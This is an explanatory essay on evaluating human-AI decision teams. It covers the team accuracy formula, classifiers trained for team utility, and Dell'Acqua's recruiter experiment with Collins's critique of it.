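# Evaluating human-AI teams rather than models alone

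## What a team evaluation measures and how it can reverse a ranking of models

Researchers usually evaluate an AI model by running it on labelled cases, whose right answers are already established. The model's accuracy is the share of cases where its output matches the label. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to see how researchers score models that choose between two options. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT.

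For many of these models, though, a person makes the final decision. A radiologist sees that software has marked a scan as suspicious and then writes the report herself. A loan officer sees a risk score and then approves or declines the loan. A person and an AI system that produce a decision together are a human-AI team, and the person, who can accept or change the system's output, is the reviewer. The reviewer may correct a wrong output or replace a right one with a mistake. A model's score on labelled cases measures the decisions that would result without a reviewer, so it doesn't show how often she does either.

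Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, argues that evaluators should therefore test whether the team is ready to work together, which a model's score cannot show. *READY or Not* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents in companies. It reports the reliability, oversight burden and operating cost of a specific pairing of agent and human oversight, rather than certifying the agent alone.

### Three arms

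A full team evaluation has three conditions, or arms. In the human-alone arm, people decide without the AI. In the AI-alone arm, the AI's output counts as the decision. In the team arm, people can see the AI's output when they decide. The result is called augmentation if the team does better than the person alone, and complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, if the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

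*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier experiments), describes two tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the team got 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone got 81% and the team got 90%. The bird team shows complementarity, because it beat both the people and the AI working alone. The hotel team shows only augmentation, because it beat the people but not the AI. An evaluator who hadn't tested the AI alone would have reported a 14-point gain on the hotel reviews and missed that the team scored four points below the AI.

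Evaluators often leave out the test of the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, and only 171 came with a score for the AI alone.

Complementarity is harder to reach when the AI is the stronger party, but it does happen. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check the facts in 1,918 sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% and individual raters on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI had the least confidence, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to the raters raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, and giving the raters search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's verdict, raised it to 91.3%. This setup divides the work between people and the AI more than it has people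 review every output, so the results show what a team can achieve but offer little evidence of how a reviewer who sees each verdict will use it.

### Relying too much and too little

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output (overreliance) or rejecting a correct one (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the terms this way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more strictly, counting only cases where the person first decided correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The strict definition isolates the harm the AI did, but it requires a record of the person's initial decision. The broad definition is the relevant one for the quality of the final decision, because accepting a wrong output results in a wrong decision whatever the reviewer initially thought.

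Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The term comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) presented some of this research, done at NASA's Ames Research Center. In an experiment with pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An aid can improve people's overall performance even when they show automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with an aid that was 94% reliable. They handled more of the 100 events correctly than students without the aid (88.67 against 83.68), but still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although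 they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate.

The quality of a reviewer's decisions depends on which AI outputs she accepts, not just how many. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that is right on seven cases out of ten and a reviewer who accepts seven of its ten outputs. If she accepts the seven correct outputs, the team scores 100%. If all three outputs she rejects are correct, it scores 40%.

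### The formula for team accuracy

Three quantities determine the team's score: the model's accuracy *p*, the share *k* of its right outputs that the reviewer leaves unchanged, and the catch rate *c*, which is the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects.

A final decision can be right by two routes. Either the output was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share *p·k* of all cases, or the output was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)·*c*. The routes cannot overlap, so

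**team accuracy = p·k + (1 − p)·c**

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides. The sum is an accounting identity, so it holds for any reviewer. Testing the model alone measures only *p*. The values of *k* and *c* depend on both the reviewer and the model, so an evaluator has to estimate them by watching people work with the model.

The catch rate has to count only the wrong suggestions that people correct, not all the ones they reject. With two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but with more options, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on 122 items where the model had low confidence, 61% of participants adopted the model's suggestion when it was wrong, and those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time.

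The formula also shows that a reviewer improves on her model only if she adds more accuracy by catching errors, (1 − *p*)·*c*, than she loses by overturning right outputs, *p*·(1 − *k*). A reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate, so she cannot improve on a model that beats chance. Schoeffer and colleagues prove this and give an example in which the reviewer accepts 70% of a 70% accurate model's outputs at random, and the team is right 58% of the time.

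Human reviewers find it harder to improve on a model as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer overturns one in a hundred of a model's right outputs. If the model is 95% accurate, she has to catch 19% of its errors for the team to match the model alone. If it is 99% accurate, she has to catch 99% of them, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. This supports the argument in In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* that, with highly accurate systems, the main worry should shift from people following wrong advice to people overriding right advice.

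### How the weaker model can win

Take two models with invented but not absurd numbers. Model A is 95% accurate. Its reviewer leaves 99% of its right outputs standing and catches 10% of its errors. Model B is 90% accurate. Its reviewer leaves 98% of right outputs standing and catches 70% of errors. For 10,000 cases the formula gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 9,500 | 9,000 |
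| Right outputs left standing | 9,405 | 8,820 |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 700 |
| Right final decisions | 9,455 | 9,520 |
| Model accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Team accuracy | 94.55% | 95.2% |

Model A scores five points higher than model B on labelled cases, but B scores 0.65 points higher when reviewers are in place. Model A's reviewer lowers its score because she corrects 50 errors and introduces 95.

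When *k* and *c* are the same for both models, each extra point of model accuracy adds (*k* − *c*) points to the team's accuracy. Reviewers nearly always keep right outputs more often than they correct wrong ones, so the more accurate model gives the more accurate team. A reversal therefore requires *k* or *c* to differ between the models, and there are at least two reasons why *c* might.

A reviewer's catch rate can fall because the model's errors change. Suppose engineers turn B into A by removing 500 of its 1,000 errors, all of them among the 700 that the reviewer used to catch. She can now catch only 200 of the remaining 500, so her catch rate drops from 70% to 40% even though her habits haven't changed. If she still leaves 98% of right outputs alone, the team scores 95.1%, slightly below its earlier score. The model's accuracy rose by five points, but the team did not improve because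 the engineers fixed mistakes that the reviewer was already catching.

The other is that the reviewer changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people quickly came to over-rely on automation that performed well and under-relied on automation that did not. For her catch rate to fall from 40% to the 10% in the table, the reviewer would have to let through 150 errors that she would have caught before, which is a large decline in care.

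The example proves that a ranking of models can flip, but also that flipping it takes a wide gap between the two reviewers. With everything else fixed, B's reviewer has to catch about 64% of errors for her team to match A's, and 68% for it to beat model A without a reviewer. Both rates are high compared with that of Skitka's students, who resisted only about a third of the wrong directives. A's team also regains its lead if its reviewer catches about 23% of errors instead of 10%.

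### When errors differ in cost

The discussion so far has treated all errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues show that this assumption is built into accuracy, and they point out how odd it is in criminal sentencing, where it makes wrongful release as bad as wrongful imprisonment.

The ranking can change again if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the 10,000 cases are scans, and that team A's 545 errors are 100 missed cancers and 445 false alarms, while team B's 480 are 200 missed cancers and 280 false alarms. If a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, team A's errors add up to 1,445 units of harm and team B's to 2,280, so team A does less harm despite making more errors. With this split, the same is true whenever a missed cancer is more than 1.65 times as bad as a false alarm.

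Differences in how much harm errors do can also justify keeping a reviewer. Reviewer A introduces 95 errors and removes 50, but she still reduces total harm if the average error she removes is more than 1.9 times as harmful as the average error she introduces. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people in the process even when the AI is more accurate on average, provided they prevent some of the rare errors that do the most damage. To determine whether they do, an evaluator has to record which errors each arm makes as well as how many.

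### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that AI should be tested together with its users may have any of three claims in mind.

- **The team differs from the model.** Team accuracy is not the same number as model accuracy.
- **The team falls below the model.** The final decisions are worse than the AI's outputs would have been.
- **A better model makes a worse team.** Replacing a model with a more accurate one lowers the quality of the final decisions.

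The claim that teams differ from their models is the weakest and follows from either of the others. The other two, that a better model can make a worse team and that a team can do worse than its model, are independent. In the worked example, the better model makes the worse team, yet team B does better than model B. An experiment on detecting lies shows the opposite combination, in which the better model makes the better team but that team does worse than its model. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were right 76% of the time, while people who saw the predictions of a low-accuracy model were right only 57% of the time.

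The claims also need different evidence. To show that a team performs worse than its model, an experimenter must compare the team with the model alone. To show that a more accurate model makes a worse team, she must test at least two models of different accuracy, with comparable reviewers for each. Fewer studies use this second design.

In theory, a more capable AI can make a team less accurate even when the worker is paying attention. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who combines the AI's evidence with her own as if the two were independent. She counts any shared evidence twice, an error known as correlation neglect, and a more capable AI can give her more to double-count. In the model, this can lower team accuracy once the share of the AI's evidence that she already holds exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the weight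 she gives the AI's evidence and β = 1 means she doesn't discount it. For a worker who fully trusts the AI, the threshold is 50%. But Kong and colleagues estimated β at 0.285 from 643 people answering questions with a chatbot, which raises the threshold to about 86%, and the overlap in their data was fairly small.

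## Classifiers trained for accuracy compared with classifiers trained for their users

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loans that borrowers will repay and loans they won't. Engineers usually train one to be right as often as possible across all its training cases. But a reviewer who accepts some outputs and decides the other cases herself relies on the classifier only for the outputs she accepts. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, an early formal treatment of this point, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) proposed training classifiers to improve the team's results instead. They answered the title's question "No" in the preprint (2020) and "not necessarily" in the published abstract.

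### Accept or solve

For each case, the classifier in their model outputs a label and a confidence *q*, its estimated probability that the label is right. The reviewer can accept the label as the final decision or ignore it and solve the case herself. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. If she solves the case herself, she also loses λ points for the time and effort. When she solves a case, she is right with probability *a*, however hard the case is.

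On average, accepting earns her *q* − (1 − *q*)β points, which is (1 + β)*q* − β. Solving earns *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ, which is (1 + β)*a* − β − λ. The −β cancels, so accepting is at least as good as solving whenever

**q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)**

In their main tests, Bansal and colleagues set *a* = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the reviewer never errs when she solves a case, but she loses half a point for the effort. Accepting a wrong answer deducts one point. The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At that confidence, accepting earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average, the same as solving. If mistakes deduct five points instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.92. If they deduct one point but the reviewer is right only 80% of the time, it falls to 0.55.

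When the classifier's confidence is below the threshold, the reviewer ignores its label, so it doesn't matter whether the label is right. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two clusters of cases, A and B. The more accurate classifier labels both correctly, but its confidence on A is so low that the reviewer solves those cases herself. The less accurate one gets B wrong, but its confidence on A is high enough for her to accept its labels there.

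Suppose each cluster holds 100 cases and the reviewer solves B herself with either classifier. With the more accurate classifier, she solves all 200 cases herself and earns 100 points. With the less accurate one, she earns 100 points on A and 50 on B, for a total of 150. Its errors on B don't lower her score because she doesn't use its labels there. If it were confidently wrong about B, she would accept its errors, lose 100 points on B and end up with zero.

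Both teams in the 150-point example decide all 200 cases correctly, so the less accurate classifier is the better teammate only because it saves the reviewer work. This is a weaker result than showing that a more accurate classifier can lead to worse final decisions. That can also happen in this model. If the reviewer never errs, the team's only errors are those the classifier makes with high confidence, so a classifier with fewer errors overall but more high-confidence ones would lower the team's accuracy.

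### Credit, recidivism and hospital data

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two synthetic datasets and four real ones: two on credit risk, one on whether defendants reoffend and one on deaths in hospital. They first trained each classifier in the standard way, then trained it further to maximise the team's expected utility, which is the number of points the team should earn on average. The table shows their results for linear classifiers before and after the further training. Actual utility is the number of points per case that the simulated team earned from its right and wrong decisions.

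| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Recidivism | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Synthetic, like the drawing | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
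| Synthetic, two moons | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |

Expected utility mostly rose while accuracy fell, as the theory predicts. But when Bansal and colleagues used linear classifiers, actual utility fell on all four real datasets and rose only on the synthetic data that resembles their drawing. It also fell on all four real datasets when they used small neural networks.

The two measures differ because expected utility scores an accepted label by the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. A label with 80% confidence scores 0.6 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong, while the reviewer actually gets 1 point or −1. If the classifier is right on 80% of such labels, they average 0.36 in expected utility and 0.6 in actual points. Solving a case scores 0.5 on both measures. The reviewer would get more points by accepting these labels, but training for expected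 utility favours a classifier that leads her to solve the cases herself.

This probably explains the FICO result. After the further training, the classifier was uncertain about every case, so the reviewer solved them all and earned exactly 0.5 points on each. Bansal and colleagues note that on the FICO and recidivism data, the original classifiers' expected utility was lower than what people would earn without them. But in actual points, the original classifiers beat unaided people on both datasets.

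Bansal and colleagues checked whether the training procedure had failed to find the best classifier by cutting each dataset to two features and searching exhaustively through the linear classifiers. The mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest actual utility, the gains on new cases from the real datasets were at most 0.007 points, and on the two credit datasets the chosen classifiers did slightly worse than the standard ones.

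The paper therefore proves that the most accurate classifier is not always the best teammate, but its tests on real data favor the most accurate classifier when scored by actual decisions. Bansal and colleagues left experiments with real reviewers to later work. They assumed that people choose rationally, trust the stated confidence and are equally accurate on every case. Their model also doesn't let reviewers become careless as the AI improves, unlike an economic model of effort that a later experiment tested on recruiters.

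### Learning where an AI fails

Real reviewers have to learn from experience when to trust an AI. The same group had studied how people do this in an online game, described in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Objects moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin suggested whether each was defective. Participants could accept the suggestion or press a button that computed the right answer. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right suggestion, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for pressing the button, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could score well only by learning where Marvin failed.

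Participants scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern, covering one kind of object (red squares, say) rather than two (red squares and small circles), and when the objects had fewer features to keep track of. Chance errors had a larger effect than either of these. The share of participants who chose correctly rose towards 100% over the game when Marvin failed on most objects of one kind and no others, but stayed close to 50% when it also failed on 15% of all other objects. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, so these results come from the better players.

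Two AIs of equal accuracy can produce human-AI teams that perform differently, because reviewers catch more of an AI's errors when they can predict them. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little research has examined how different error patterns affect teams.

A reviewer's knowledge of an AI's failures can also go out of date when the AI is updated. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure for this called the compatibility of an update, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

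In an invented example that uses the game's pay rates, the old Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects, and a participant knows which 20 it gets wrong. She presses the button for those 20, accepts the rest and earns $3.20. An update raises Marvin's accuracy to 90%, but its ten errors are all on objects the old version got right. The new version is therefore right on 70 of those 80 objects, a compatibility of 87.5%. If she keeps pressing the button for the same 20 objects, she accepts 70 right suggestions and ten wrong ones, earns $1.20 and gets 90 final decisions right instead of 100. The harm ends once she learns which objects the new version gets wrong, and she can then earn $3.60.

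Bansal and colleagues found that more accurate but incompatible updates can hurt a team's performance, and that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose adding a penalty during training for errors that the old version didn't make. Developers can adjust the size of the penalty to choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

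### What explanations do to reliance

A developer might instead try to help reviewers by having the AI explain each output, hoping that a bad explanation will help them spot a wrong output. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved team accuracy, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better than the team in those studies. To give people more room to contribute, they picked test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as a person.

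The study's 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

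Every human-AI team was more accurate than both the AI alone and people alone. On the beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, teams scored 88% when the AI explained its preferred answer.

That flat average combined two opposite effects. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right but, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, also when it was wrong. In the formula for team accuracy, *k* rose and *c* fell. With an AI that is 84% accurate, one extra point of *k* offsets a loss of about five points of *c*, so an evaluator who records only team accuracy can miss a noticeable decline in how well a reviewer catches errors.

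The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, participants who saw its explanations did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. They also showed participants the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less with its doubtful answers, but they didn't become significantly more accurate overall, since someone who rejects a doubtful answer still has to find the right one.

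### Training on how people take advice

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI*, ran a test with real people, which the accept-or-solve model lacked. They assumed that people take an AI's advice when they are unsure of their own answer, not when the AI is confident. They therefore trained an image classifier with each image weighted by one minus people's confidence in their own answer, so that images people were unsure about counted more. They estimated that confidence from how much 206 pilot participants agreed on the images.

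In the main experiment, 130 other people sorted pictures. Half the pictures showed five familiar objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, and half showed five dog breeds. Each person worked with either a standard classifier or the one with weighted training.

| Pictures | Standard AI alone | Weighted AI alone | Team with standard AI | Team with weighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
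| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted classifier was six points less accurate than the standard one, but its team's final decisions were seven points more accurate. The results for the object pictures show how this happened. The weighted classifier got 37% of them wrong and its team got 14% wrong, so people must have corrected at least 62% of its errors. That rate is plausible because training had shifted the classifier's errors towards pictures that people easily recognise, such as a golf ball.

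But the choice between these two classifiers was somewhat artificial. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both early, at roughly human accuracy, because fully trained versions would have been too accurate for people to add much. In simulations, the weighted classifier kept its advantage over a range of accuracies, but a developer who could finish the training would have little reason to use either.

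The weighted classifier's mistakes on easy pictures may also make people trust it less. In the model used by Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, the chance that a reviewer follows the AI on a case she is unsure about equals how often it agrees with her on cases she feels sure about. If it contradicts her on 30% of the cases she feels sure about, she takes its advice on only 70% of the cases she is unsure about. Training the AI for the hard cases can therefore reduce how often she takes its advice. Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no single classifier can be the best both at agreeing with her and at correcting her. They train one for each purpose and show her the answer of whichever is more confident.

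They tested this on the same pictures, but with teams simulated from the pilot data. Among single classifiers, a less accurate one still produced a slightly better team. It was trained for the team's results and was 65.0% accurate, and its team was 70.9% accurate. The standard classifier was 69.9% accurate, and its team 69.1%. The pair of classifiers produced the best team, at 75.1%. The pair was also by far the most accurate AI they tested, at 82.6%, so the team with simulated reviewers scored 7.5 points lower than the pair alone.

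## Recruiters screening job applications with better and worse AI

As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer has less reason to check its outputs, because she finds fewer mistakes for the same work. If she cuts back far enough, the team can miss more errors than it did with the weaker AI. Economists call AI quality and human effort substitutes when more of one leads people to supply less of the other. The experiment most often cited for this effect is in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired professional recruiters to screen job applications and gave them AIs of different accuracy.

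He concluded that recruiters with the worse AI were more accurate than recruiters with the better one. This is true on a measure that accounts for the recruiters' confidence, but the two groups were too close to tell apart on the number of right decisions.

### When checking is worth the effort

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to hire. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher scores. The recruiter can decide from the score alone, or she can examine the candidate herself, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort that lowers her payoff by *C*. She gets 1 point for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one.

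A number *a* sets the AI's precision. Good candidates' scores have the probability density a·sᵃ⁻¹, and bad candidates' scores have the density a·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹. When *a* is 1, the score carries no information. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores crowd towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

**P = sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)**

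As in Bansal and colleagues' accept-or-solve model, the recruiter makes the effort only when the AI leaves her unsure enough, which here means P is between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.2, she examines candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%, and follows the AI on the rest.

The case *a* = 2 is easy to work by hand, because P then equals *s* and every score is equally likely. She follows the AI on scores below 0.2 or above 0.8, which is 40% of candidates. The AI is wrong about a tenth of these, so the team gets 4% of all candidates wrong. The same calculation for three values of *a* gives:

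| AI's own accuracy | Candidates she examines | Catch rate | Team accuracy | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (*a* = 1.5) | 90% | 96% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 75% (*a* = 2) | 60% | 84% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 87.5% (*a* = 3) | 26% | 70% | 96.3% | 0.91 |

When the AI improves from 65% to 75%, the team's accuracy falls by 2.6 points because the recruiter examines far fewer candidates. The next improvement recovers very little of that loss. The AI has to reach about 96% before the team is as accurate as it was with the 65% AI. Dell'Acqua describes the curve as U-shaped. The team is never wrong if the AI is perfect, or if it is useless and the recruiter therefore examines everyone.

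The recruiter in this model knows exactly how good the AI is, and every improvement leaves her better off, as the last column shows. The firm loses because it wants correct decisions and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects and wants to complete as many as possible successfully. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises the team's output, because she spends the time she saves on further projects. Output can fall only if she overestimates the AI and withdraws too much effort. In both this model and Dell'Acqua's, a better AI benefits a worker with accurate beliefs by her own standard, but in Dell'Acqua's model, the time she saves produces nothing for the firm.

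Even in Dell'Acqua's model, a better AI doesn't always make a team worse. His experiment compared AIs with 75% and 85% accuracy. In the model, switching from the 75% AI to the 85% AI lowers team accuracy from 99.0% to 98.4% if C, the burden of effort, is 0.1, leaves it at about 96% if C is 0.2, and raises it from 91.0% to 92.9% if C is 0.3. The direction of the change depends on C, which the experiment didn't measure.

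The model also assumes that effort always produces the right answer, so a recruiter never overturns a correct output and can err only by checking too little. This assumption lets Dell'Acqua prove that people who underestimate the AI make better decisions. He acknowledges that it rules out overconfident reviewers who override correct outputs, but the recruiters in his experiment often did this.

### The experiment

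Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year's experience through an online freelance platform. He paid them their usual rate for an hour's work, $40.25 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 that depended on their accuracy. Each recruiter screened 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to call for an interview. He instructed them to judge candidates on mathematical ability alone.

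To score the decisions against the candidates' actual ability, he built the applications from the records of PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that tests people's numeracy. He counted a decision as right if the recruiter interviewed someone whose numeracy was above a set threshold or rejected someone whose numeracy was below it.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to four arms of 45 or 46 people. One arm had no AI, one had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and one had a "perfect" AI that reported the right answer. The 85% AI was the best of the algorithms that some 400 software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. He told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was.

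All recruiters screened the first four applications alone and the next eight with whatever help their arm received. After each of these 12, they learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32, which they screened without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, so the comparison between the better and worse AI includes 81 people.

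### Right decisions and confident ones

The figures below add his estimated effect for each arm to the average of the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

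The recruiters with the worse AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the better AI. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect (p = 0.52).

The recruiters with better and worse AI differed more clearly on the confidence-weighted score. They rated their confidence in each decision on a five-step scale, and scores ran from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for an equally confident right one. The group with the worse AI scored 0.21 points higher (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after Dell'Acqua also controlled for the recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four applications).

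Most of this gap must come from recruiters' confidence. One extra right decision in a hundred can add at most 0.09 to the average score, by replacing the worst possible score with the best. The other 0.12 or more comes from recruiters being surer when they were right or less sure when they were wrong. That change in confidence could help a firm that gives doubtful cases a second look, but not one that acts on the yes or no alone.

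The follow rates show how the two groups reached such similar accuracy. Because each decision had only two options, a group's follow rate and accuracy determine how many right and wrong AI outputs it overturned. Out of 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI overturned about 18 of its 85 right outputs and corrected about eight of its 15 wrong ones. Recruiters with the worse AI overturned about 23 of 75 right outputs and corrected about 24 of 25 wrong ones.

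In the formula for team accuracy, *k* was higher with the better AI (78% against 69%) and *c* was much lower (52% against 95%), which is the pattern required for a reversal. These figures are rough because they combine estimates from separate regressions. A 95% catch rate is also hard to believe for people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

Dell'Acqua also used the random assignment to the better or worse AI to estimate how following the AI more often affected accuracy. The estimate was negative, and significant only at the 10% level on the confidence-weighted score. This method essentially divides the gap in accuracy between the two groups by the gap in how often they followed the AI, so it restates the main comparison in other units and adds no separate evidence.

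### Who fell asleep

The times don't show that the better AI made recruiters less attentive than they would have been without it, although the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests that it did. Recruiters with the better AI spent 1.4 seconds less on each application than those without AI, a difference well within the margin of error. Recruiters with the worse AI spent ten seconds more than those without AI, an increase of half. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many times they clicked to open parts of an application.

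The model correctly predicts that people work longer with the worse of the two AIs. But it also implies that any useful AI reduces effort compared with having none, and the 75% AI increased it. Perhaps recruiters spent the extra time deciding whether to believe recommendations they doubted. If so, a mediocre AI adds work that the model leaves out, since it includes only the ways an AI reduces effort.

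Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the worse AI to experienced recruiters. Those who said they had considerable experience were 3.1 points more accurate with the worse AI than without AI, and 1.0 point more accurate with the better AI. Less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points with the worse AI and 2.5 with the better one. These differences are small compared with their margins of error. The effect of experience is clearer with the perfect AI, which raised accuracy by 16.8 points among less experienced recruiters and by 10.9 among experienced ones, who seem to have overridden it more.

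Recruiters with the worse AI became faster without losing accuracy. In the paper's comparison, their advantage over the group without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second, although the abstract says that they learned to work with the AI and improved.

### Collins's critique

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) objects that the comparison between the two groups of recruiters leaves out the AI alone. The better AI was right 85% of the time, and recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so their changes lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Recruiters with the worse AI were almost exactly as accurate as that AI alone. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

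His point also undermines the usual explanation of the result. If recruiters had stopped paying attention entirely and accepted everything the better AI recommended, they would have been far more accurate. Those with the perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although their instructions said it was right more than 99% of the time. The recruiters' largest losses came from underreliance, which the model rules out. The experiment's evidence that a team can do worse than its AI is therefore much stronger than its evidence that a better AI can make a team worse.

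Collins also notes that the arms differed in how the instructions described the AI, as well as in its accuracy. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it selected and that it had made "a few" mistakes. They said that the worse AI had performed "well", that the company was "pleased" and that it had made "some" mistakes. Any of these phrases might have changed how hard people worked. The eight practice applications could do little to correct the impression, since the better AI would on average get only about one more of them right. If the wording produced the effect, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. Collins proposes an experiment that varies the descriptions separately from the algorithms.

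The two algorithms may also have made different kinds of mistakes. If the 75% AI made more of its errors on easy cases, as Mahmood and colleagues' weighted classifier did, recruiters would have caught more of them without trying any harder.

One of Collins's criticisms is mistaken. He writes that the preregistration, the plan Dell'Acqua filed before the experiment, highlighted the confidence measure rather than the interview decision, though he adds that he couldn't check because the plan was under embargo. According to the paper, Dell'Acqua preregistered both. The choice between them still matters because only one measure shows a difference, and it only just does.

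Collins expected the difference in accuracy not to replicate and was more hopeful about the difference in time. Neither a replication nor a journal version of the paper seems to have appeared since. In 2026 the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited the 2022 working paper and called its results "clear and striking", without mentioning that the groups made about the same number of right decisions.

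Popular accounts exaggerate the findings. In an excerpt from his book *Co-Intelligence* on Big Think, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI "blindly followed" its recommendations, but they rejected about a quarter of them. In a passage that Collins quotes, Mollick adds that these recruiters made worse decisions than those with no AI, but their decisions were slightly better, with 74.4% right against 72.3%.

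### Whether lost effort outweighs better advice

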